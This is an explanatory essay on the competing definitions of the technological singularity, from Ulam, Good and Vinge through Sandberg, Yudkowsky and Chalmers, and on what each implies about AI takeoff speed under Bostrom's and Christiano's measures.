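# Definitions of the technological singularity and what they imply about takeoff speed

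## What do "technological singularity" and "takeoff speed" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technological progress, most often through artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or far-reaching that it radically changes the world. Writers disagree about what the event would be. Some mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, others mean a runaway process in which such machines build better ones, and others mean the point past which people alive today cannot foresee anything. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, reports that the term is used inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

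Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from about human level to superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Whether a technological singularity would be sudden depends on what the speaker means by "singularity", but the word sounds sudden, so people easily confuse it with takeoff speed. The word already had two other meanings before it was applied to technology.

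### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a well-defined value. An example is 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. One year before T, the value is 1. A tenth of a year before, it is 10, and a thousandth of a year before, it is 1,000. The value grows without bound as t nears T, and at T the formula requires division by zero. After T it gives negative numbers, so it no longer works as a model of a population or a stock of computers. A quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date has a finite-time singularity, or a literal singularity.

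Physics has singularities too. The equations of general relativity give a curvature of space-time that grows without limit at the center of a black hole. The event horizon is a surface farther out, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light, so an outside observer can't see what happens there. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon itself. A writer who compares the future to a black hole may therefore mean that some quantity will grow without limit, or only that we can't see past a certain point.

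### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest source in the usual history is an obituary. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed, he wrote, to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That is a single sentence in a long article, and it follows a remark about von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. It contains no thinking machines, no date and no formula. Ulam did not even specify which of the two men chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann. ("Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than 1/(T − t) does. Nothing in the obituary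 shows that Ulam meant it technically.)

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British mathematician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

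The argument gives a reason to expect a sequence of better machines but does not establish how quickly each would follow the last. If each generation were harder to design than the one before by a wide enough margin, the sequence could continue and still slow down. Good's word "explosion" suggests that the sequence would not slow down, but the two steps of the argument do not show this. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

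Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which his own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He predicted there that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge meant that nobody could see past the transition, an idea for which a physicist would choose the black hole's horizon rather than its center. He thought science-fiction writers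 already faced this difficulty, because to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, they had to include a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

In the 2001 interview, Vinge also distinguished his idea from the one in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Both involve a future that becomes unknowable, but Vinge read von Neumann as attributing this to technological progress in general, while his own explanation was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

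Vinge's longer and far better-known statement is a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, published as *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. It names four routes: a computer that is itself superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

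Vinge's essay uses "singularity" in at least three senses. The first is the creation of superhuman minds, since Vinge writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The second is Good's feedback loop. Vinge describes a future in which hardware stops improving and no superhuman intelligence emerges, and says it would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The third is a limit on what people can predict. Earlier in the essay, he calls the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded", and two years later, in a *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

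Vinge expected all three to arrive together, and they might, but his fourth route shows how one could occur without the others. Biological enhancement could, over several generations, produce people somewhat more intelligent than anyone alive today, with no runaway and plenty of time for everyone else to adjust their expectations. Anders Sandberg makes the same complaint about Vinge's essay in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, which sorts the meanings in use into nine types. He writes that the essay "uses several meanings" and that writers often merge elements that are likely, but not certain, to occur in parallel.

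Vinge described the speed of the change vividly but imprecisely. He wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye" and that developments once thought a million years off would probably happen within a century. When he wondered about the aftermath, he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. The only trend he cited was the steady improvement of computer hardware, which bears on when a superhuman machine might become possible but is much weaker evidence about how fast things would move afterwards. He inferred that the singularity will probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution because it involves an intellectual runaway. He gave readers who don't accept the runaway little reason to expect that speed.

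### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway". In everyday speech "exponential" means very fast, but it has a narrower meaning in mathematics, and much of the argument about singularities depends on that meaning. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every ten years eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity grows, so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Vinge's description of machines creating more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale" sounds closer to hyperbolic growth.

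The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and first double after ten years. One keeps doubling every ten years. The other takes half as long to double each time.

| Doublings completed | Size | Years elapsed, constant doubling time | Length of latest doubling when each is half the last | Years elapsed when each is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 years | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 years | 15 |
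| 3 | 8 | 30 | 2.5 years | 17.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 1.25 years | 18.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 7.5 months | 19.375 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | about 7 days | 19.98 |

The elapsed time in the last column approaches 20 years but never reaches it, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 20. Infinitely many doublings occur before then. The sizes in the table exactly match the formula 20/(20 − t), which is the function from the start of this section with T set to 20 years, multiplied by 20.

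No real quantity would follow the formula to infinity. It would have to double in a week by the tenth doubling and in about ten minutes by the twentieth, and eventually limits on materials, energy or construction time would interfere. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also regrets that the word "singularity" has led some readers to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

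The shape of a curve also does not determine how fast it rises in any given decade. An exponential process that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, while the hyperbolic process in the table doubles once in that time. Someone who knows only that AI progress is "hyperbolic" or "exponential" cannot tell whether the next few years will be calm. They would also need to know the current doubling time and, if growth is hyperbolic, how far away T is.

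### Two measures of takeoff speed

Some definitions of the singularity include its speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an "intelligence explosion" or "technological singularity" as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. A slow singularity is impossible under this definition, but only because they define the term to cover only fast ones. Asking how fast the change would be requires a measure that allows more than one answer, and there are two main ones.

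In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff speed by how long machines take to go from human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories matter to Bostrom because they determine which responses are feasible. A takeoff lasting decades would leave time for new laws and institutions, but very little could be done in a few hours. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

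Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff speed by economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes a dispute between people who expect a breakthrough within a small group, the "fast" view, and people who expect a continuous acceleration spread more widely, the "slow" view, which Christiano holds. He made the slow view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff involves growth far outside modern experience. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, whereas at 3 percent a year output takes about 23 years to double.

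Christiano's test concerns the order of two events, while Bostrom measures the time from human level to superintelligence, so one scenario can be slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. Suppose that AI systems well short of human ability spread through offices and factories, and that world output doubles between 2032 and 2036. In 2037 a laboratory builds a human-level machine, which becomes superintelligent in three days, and output then doubles within a year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, but a fast one by Bostrom's measure because the machine went from human level to superintelligence in three days.

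Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can also give the same takeoff opposite labels. Suppose a human-level machine appears in 2035 and takes thirty years to become superintelligent, while regulation keeps AI out of most work and output grows by 3 percent a year. In 2065 governments lift the restrictions and output doubles within twelve months. This takeoff is slow on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's test, since no four-year doubling preceded the one-year doubling. If superintelligence destroyed the human economy before output had ever doubled in a year, Christiano's test could not classify the takeoff, but Bostrom's scale still could.

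These cases are invented, and the first may seem contrived. A simpler example shows that a takeoff can count as slow by Christiano's test and still feel abrupt to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so that world output is the sum of human and AI output, and assumes that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, then four years before AI output matches it, AI output is a little over 1 and the total is about 101. Over the next four years the total rises to 104, 111, 133 and 200, and a year later it reaches 400, the first time it has doubled in one year. In the four years before that doubling, the total rose from 101 to 200, just short of double. Any ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. Yet AI output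 went from about 1 percent of human output to three times human output in five years, and for the first two of those years the economic statistics would have shown only quick growth.

History gives a rough idea of how demanding the test is. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, and probably an earlier one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It found none since, so on these figures the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. The estimates for the ancient world are sparse, and two cases are too few for a reliable base rate. They do indicate that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense is possible, though it would be the first in about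 five thousand years.

Other measures use different start and end points. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures the time from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could perform all of them. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 50 percent chance that this takes less than three years and about a 25 percent chance that it takes less than one. When the same author applies the 20 and 100 percent thresholds to AI research alone, those chances drop to about 30 and 10 percent. His expectations about AI are the same in both forecasts. The chances differ because he expects automation to reach AI research before the rest of the economy, so the second measure starts counting earlier.

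## Which definitions compete, and do they pick out the same event?

The competing definitions do not all pick out the same event. Some refer to an achievement, such as building the first machine smarter than any person. Others refer to a process, or to a limit on what people can foresee. In 2010 Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature and named people who had used each.

| Meaning | What the singularity is | Proponents on Sandberg's list |
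|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with matching economic and social change | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist; John Smart, futurist |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good; Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist |
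| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute, a research organization that Yudkowsky co-founded |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organization, for example when AI succeeds humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, priest and paleontologist; Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, cyberneticists |
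| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis ends the old pattern of growth | Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, physicists |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts to slow | The FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist movement; Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | Few if any, with Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory as a possible exception |

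Some of these definitions overlap. An intelligence explosion is a special case of self-improving technology, in which intelligence is what improves. But most of the events they describe can occur separately. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and still overtakes people. An economy could also grow exponentially for a long time through better crops, batteries and medicines without producing a mind smarter than a person's.

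The definitions differ even on whether the singularity is in the future. One defines it as the inflexion point of an S-curve, and Sandberg mentions such a curve fitted to the history of physics, with its inflexion point in 1925.

Sandberg adds distinctions that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity can be local, if one machine or a small group pulls far ahead, or global, if the whole economy changes together. It can also be fast or slow, on time scales that range from the speed of computers to the speed of history. Writers also differ over whether the important thing is a single event or a long process. Eden (2010) asked a conference on computing and philosophy whether a singularity is a discontinuity, like a phase transition, or a process, like the "waves" of social change described by the futurist Alvin Toffler.

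Sandberg's scheme therefore separates what "singularity" means from how fast and how concentrated the takeoff would be. Christiano's "fast" and "slow" views of takeoff each pair a speed with a degree of concentration. But one laboratory could pull ahead of everyone else over twenty years, which would be a concentrated but slow takeoff, so evidence that AI progress will be concentrated does not by itself show that it will be fast.

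### Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg thinks the nine meanings fall into three main groups. Yudkowsky had proposed much the same grouping in a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes three schools of thought and gives each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up. People underestimate it, on this view, because they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. LessWrong's wiki entry on the singularity gives one such forecast, Kurzweil's date of 2045.

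Yudkowsky calls the prediction horizon the "event horizon". The core claim of this definition is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that a future with smarter minds will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

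The intelligence explosion school starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can also improve intelligence, each can keep improving the other. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress speeds up from the time scale of neurons to that of transistors. The process then produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

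That strong claim has two parts, and only the second concerns speed. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others on average, a single improvement would lead to ten in total and the process would die out. At 1.1 it would keep growing, and the fiftieth round would contain about 117 improvements. But if each round took ten years, the fiftieth would come five centuries after the start. The average determines whether the process continues, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky gets a fast takeoff from the second part, which is about transistors.

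Yudkowsky holds that the three core claims support one another and that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He doesn't explain how the core claims support one another, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If technology is accelerating, machines smarter than humans may arrive sooner than people expect. Those machines can then help design their successors, which would help sustain the acceleration, and a world with such minds would probably be very strange. This support falls short of proof, because someone could accept that technology accelerates and still doubt that it will ever produce a mind smarter than a human one.

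His example of the conflict uses Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2039 and a forecaster extends Moore's law to 2099. The number of transistors would double thirty times in those sixty years, so chips in 2099 would have about a billion times as many as in 2039. This forecast fits the strong claim about accelerating change but contradicts the other two. On the strong event horizon claim, nobody can make such a forecast, because it requires guessing what minds smarter than ours will do. On the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is much too slow, because it assumes chip design will continue at the pace of human engineers. If machine designers thought a thousand times as fast as people and thinking speed were the only limit on their work, they would complete sixty years of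 it in about three weeks.

The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict. Someone who thinks that everything after the arrival of superhuman intelligence is unpredictable can't also predict that intelligence will then rise rapidly. So the strong event horizon thesis gives no support to a fast takeoff and implies that nobody could know about one in advance.

There are good reasons to reject the thesis that the world after a singularity would be unpredictable. A weak chess player can't name Deep Blue's next move but can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. Bostrom argued along similar lines in 1998, in a set of responses titled *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that, barring a serious mistake, it would have its creators' values, so people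 who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it would make. The first forecast is speculative, and the second rests on a large assumption, that no serious mistake is made. But he also noted that total unpredictability would leave people with no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not know the effect of anything they did, and few people who worry about superintelligence accept that conclusion.

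These objections don't refute the core claim that the future will be strange and hard to foresee, but that claim does not identify a date. Tim Tyler points out in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that different things become unpredictable on different time scales. Some are uncertain a few seconds ahead, while others are predictable over billions of years. Being hard to predict is also different from changing quickly. Weather forecasts become unreliable after a couple of weeks, although the weather does not speed up at that point.

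### Premises and conclusions

Yudkowsky complains that most other definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. His example is the Extropian FAQ, which defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asks what makes this moment interesting, apart from the definition, and what would follow from reaching it. He thinks an idea needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition" to count as even a thesis.

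The threshold definition, which says the singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, does not pass this test on its own because it gives no reason to expect the event or to care about it. Vinge supplied these reasons in a September 1998 reply to his critics, where he reduced his position to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The first claim has a premise, continued technical progress, and the second is a consequence that someone could dispute, so adding them makes the threshold definition part of a thesis.

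Vinge does not mention speed in either claim. In the same exchange, he called extremely rapid development "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that passage and objected that Vinge had given no analysis to support it. To conclude that a fast takeoff would follow the threshold, Vinge would have needed a further premise about how quickly superhuman machines could improve on themselves.

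Yudkowsky's test is good for theories but harsh for definitions. Nobody expects the definition of "earthquake" to include an argument that earthquakes happen. A richer definition may settle in advance what a bare one leaves its users to find out. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the singularity in four parts: it is an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people triggers it, the change lasts "at most, perhaps a decade", and its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee. Like Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, Wood's rules out a slow singularity by its wording alone.

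Bostrom raised a similar problem in the 1998 comments. He asked what we should say if technological development became extremely fast and superhuman AI arrived, as Vinge expected, but people could still predict a good deal about what came afterwards. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question" but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

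### The same future under different definitions

An invented example shows that the definitions can place the singularity decades apart. Suppose that AI equals the best humans at every intellectual task in year 0 and far exceeds them in year 3. Technology grows fastest in year 10, computing reaches its physical ceiling in year 40, and nothing ever becomes infinite. The table applies Sandberg's nine meanings to this future, along with the version of the limit definition that places the singularity at the moment computing reaches its ceiling.

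| Definition | Date of the singularity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No single date; a period ending in year 10 | Growth speeds up until it peaks |
| Self-improving technology | No single date; under way long before year 0 | People have always used tools to make better tools |
| Intelligence explosion | Years 0 to 3, or never | The answer depends on whether the AI did the improving |
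| Emergence of superintelligence | Just after year 0, or year 3 | "Smarter than human" comes before "far smarter" |
| Prediction horizon | Just after year 0 for Vinge; otherwise no clear date | The answer depends on what people fail to foresee |
| Phase transition | None given | The example leaves open who or what runs society |
| Complexity disaster | Never | No crisis occurs |
| Inflexion point | Year 10 | Growth is at its fastest |
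| Physical ceiling | Year 40 | Computing can grow no further |
| Infinite progress | Never | Every quantity stays finite |

Even the threshold definition can give two dates, depending on its wording. AI only equals the best humans in year 0, so the singularity comes just after that under the Singularity Institute's wording, which requires AI smarter than humans. If the definition requires superintelligence, the singularity comes in year 3. Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between those two points, so treating the wordings as interchangeable amounts to assuming that takeoff takes no time.

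The example gives dates and levels of ability but no causes, so it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion took place. There was one if the AI systems of year 0 designed the systems of year 3, but not if human engineers did all the work, although a graph of machine intelligence would look the same in both cases. The prediction horizon raises a different problem. Someone who correctly predicted the whole sequence would have foreseen the years in which growth peaked and computing stopped growing, but according to the strong event horizon claim, nobody could have justified such a forecast.

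The length of the takeoff also depends on where it ends. In this scenario, getting from human level to superintelligence takes three years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Getting from human level to the physical ceiling takes forty, which would be slow if the same categories applied. People could call this a three-year or a forty-year takeoff while agreeing on everything that happened. They could also disagree about whether it was a singularity under Wood's definition, because the change would be short enough to count if it ended in year 3 or year 10, but not if it continued until year 40.

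### The case for dropping the word

Several writers want to abandon the term because it has so many meanings. One is Bostrom (2014), who also objects in *Superintelligence* to the techno-utopian associations it has picked up. Most of those meanings have nothing to do with his argument, so he drops the word and writes about an intelligence explosion, in particular the prospect of machine superintelligence. He also says that the case for taking that prospect seriously need not rest on growth curves.

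That last point is, I think, a better reason for the change than tidiness.

Because "singularity" is used for nine different ideas, readers can mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a graph of transistor counts is relevant to accelerating change, but a reader who knows only that it concerns "the singularity" may take it as evidence that machines will rapidly redesign themselves. Sandberg warns that historical growth data probably can't support or refute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

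Other critics object to what the word "singularity" suggests. Tyler argues that exponential curves have no singular point, because every part looks like every other part, and that the word wrongly implies either that something becomes infinite or that the event happens only once. In a later talk, *Against The Singularity*, he adds that historians already have a word for radical change, "revolution", as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The writer Ramez Naam said in a debate published as Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* that people should stop using the word if nothing is going to infinity. These objections are about vocabulary and don't count against a very fast but finite takeoff.

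*17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) collects sixteen descriptions, several from people who never used the term, and leaves the seventeenth for the reader to fill in. Danaylov concludes that people use the word to show, or to hide, their ignorance. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is harsher, arguing that the concept's vagueness leaves room for unfounded claims and extreme scenarios. His own account adds another definition, in which human and machine intelligence merge and then develop together, benevolently and irreversibly. Vinge's essay would not fit this definition, because Vinge thought superhuman machines might well end the human era.

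Tyler and Bostrom both prefer Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", and the LessWrong wiki entry treats that as the sense its community mainly discusses. The phrase is useful because it names a mechanism, so people can ask whether the mechanism would work. But it can't replace "singularity" everywhere. If human engineers built a superintelligent machine that never improved itself or designed a successor, that would meet the threshold definition without an intelligence explosion. "Explosion" also suggests speed, as "singularity" does.

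## What follows about takeoff speed if the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence?

No takeoff speed follows from the threshold definition alone. Sandberg quotes the Singularity Institute's version: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This describes an achievement and doesn't specify the rate of progress before or after it. If a laboratory builds a machine slightly more intelligent than any person, the singularity has happened, whether the next slightly better machine takes a week or a century.

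Writers who expect a fast takeoff therefore need a separate claim about speed. Vinge opened his 1993 essay by predicting the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, then added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." The threshold definition covers only the first prediction, so the second needs separate support. Muehlhauser and Salamon also claim separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, include "fairly rapidly" in their description of the event, but they set out to identify the assumptions that would make it plausible and the evidence for them. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes accelerated growth part of the hypothesis he disputes.

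The duration of a takeoff is the gap in capability between human level and superintelligence divided by the average rate at which machines close it. Anyone who infers a fast takeoff from this definition has to argue that the gap is small, that machines are already closing it quickly, or that their progress will speed up before they reach superintelligence.

### A narrow human range

Machines improving at a steady rate could overtake people quickly if people differ little in intelligence. Sandberg calls the simplest version of this idea "linear takeover" and bases it on a sketch by Yudkowsky. In this model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence follows Y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b is the gain per year and t is the number of years.

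Suppose machines start at 0 and gain one point a year, and the least able person scores 50. If the most able person scores 55, machines take fifty years to reach the human range and five more to cross it. If the most able person scores 50.5, the crossing takes six months. Machines improve at the same constant rate in both cases.

The arrival of superhuman intelligence could still surprise people. Sandberg suggests that we notice differences between minds much more readily when they are near our own level than when they are far below it. He models perceived intelligence as an exponential curve, e^(a+bt). If a machine's actual intelligence rises steadily by one point a year, its perceived intelligence multiplies by about 2.7 every year. Observers would see almost no change for decades and then a jump.

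But a takeoff ends at superintelligence, and a narrow human range does little to bring that closer. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) suggests a demanding standard, under which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If a mouse scores 10 on the scale above and the best human scores 55, superintelligence starts at 100, and machines need another 45 years to reach it after overtaking everyone. If the best human scores 50.5, it starts at 91, and they need another 40.5 years. Making the human range ten times narrower shortens the crossing from five years to six months but removes only a tenth of the time that comes after it. Superintelligence would still be decades away on this model, though people who had watched machines cross the human range in six months might expect it within a year or two.

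It is also hard to say whether the human range is narrow, because intelligence has no natural unit. Similarly, Chalmers says that if his own argument for superintelligence succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Years are a better unit for measuring the range of human ability. A chess program first beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967, and Deep Blue defeated the world champion thirty years later. That is not a narrow range, although chess is only one game, and both the hardware and the effort changed greatly over the period. In a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers remarks that all the human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This suggests that there is plenty of room beyond us, but engineers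 could still take a long time to cross even a small corner.

### Machines that design better machines

The usual reason for expecting machine intelligence to improve faster and faster is Good's argument that smarter machines would design still smarter ones. Chalmers wrote the most careful version. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each with a time limit.

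| Premise | Chalmers's name for it | Time limit | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Equivalence | Centuries | Brain emulation and evolution |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Extension | Decades | Engineers can improve the method that produced AI |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Amplification | Decades | Each system can design a better one |

Every premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

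Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that reproduced human behavior would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Both arguments concern when a takeoff could begin and don't address how long it would last.

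The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate emulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. Learning algorithms usually are, because programmers can improve them. Chalmers expects that AI will come from an extendible method, or from one such as emulation that helps people find an extendible method soon afterwards.

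To argue for the third premise, Chalmers considers the first AI+ system, AI₁, and its creator, AI₀, which may be human. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. If AI₁ can create a system that exceeds it by at least δ, that system can do the same, and so on. Enough steps of at least δ will reach AI++. Each step relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

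None of these steps has a stated duration. Chalmers acknowledges that the conclusion he derives leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Later steps will then probably take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on this addition. Suppose that each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and that superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, which takes 49 generations. If each generation needs two years of design, construction and testing, the process lasts 98 years, but if each needs a week, it lasts less than a year. The proportionality thesis holds in both cases. Fast hardware would shorten the thinking in each generation, but it would not speed up a factory or a clinical trial.

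Chalmers's time limits are also loose. He thinks "within years" is a reasonable estimate for the step from AI+ to AI++ and notes that some people would say days, but he settles on decades because that is cautious and still interesting. A sixty-year takeoff might fit his limits, yet it would be slow on Bostrom's scale, so someone can accept all three of Chalmers's premises without expecting a fast takeoff.

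Good's original argument has the same gap. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel ask how fast an explosion would have to be to count as one. They read Good as mainly concerned with how the explosion begins, when a human-level machine becomes a significantly superhuman one in a short time. They think he said much less about its later speed or extent.

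### What could slow or stop the sequence

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis. Suppose a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would be smarter than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but none would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the starting system. Chalmers replies that a 10 percent improvement is more likely to produce breakthroughs that lead to much larger gains. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was not enormously greater than an average person's, yet Turing's work led to the computer. The example supports large returns at one point in history, but it can't show that they continue for dozens of generations, and Turing was working on problems that nobody had already worked through.

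Another obstacle is that the abilities people care about may not improve along with the ability to design intelligent systems. Machines might become vastly better at programming but only slightly better at medicine or politics. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives weather forecasting as an example of a task where more intelligence may help little. Small errors in the initial measurements grow over time, so the number of observations limits the accuracy of a long-range forecast, however intelligent the forecaster is. Chalmers expects enough abilities to improve together for an explosion to be interesting, but he calls how closely they are correlated an open question.

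The defeaters are the third obstacle, and Chalmers thinks the most likely ones concern motivation. Governments might forbid further work, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. He treats these as preventing superintelligence, but weaker versions would only delay it. If regulators required a five-year review before each of the 49 generations above, the reviews alone would take 245 years. So even if the rest of the argument is sound, the condition "absent defeaters" excludes some of the most important influences on speed.

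### Replies to Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's article, and he answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, four wholeheartedly agreed that a singularity is likely and about seven were wholeheartedly skeptical. Much of the skepticism concerned whether human-level AI is possible. A few contributors wrote responses that bear on takeoff speed.

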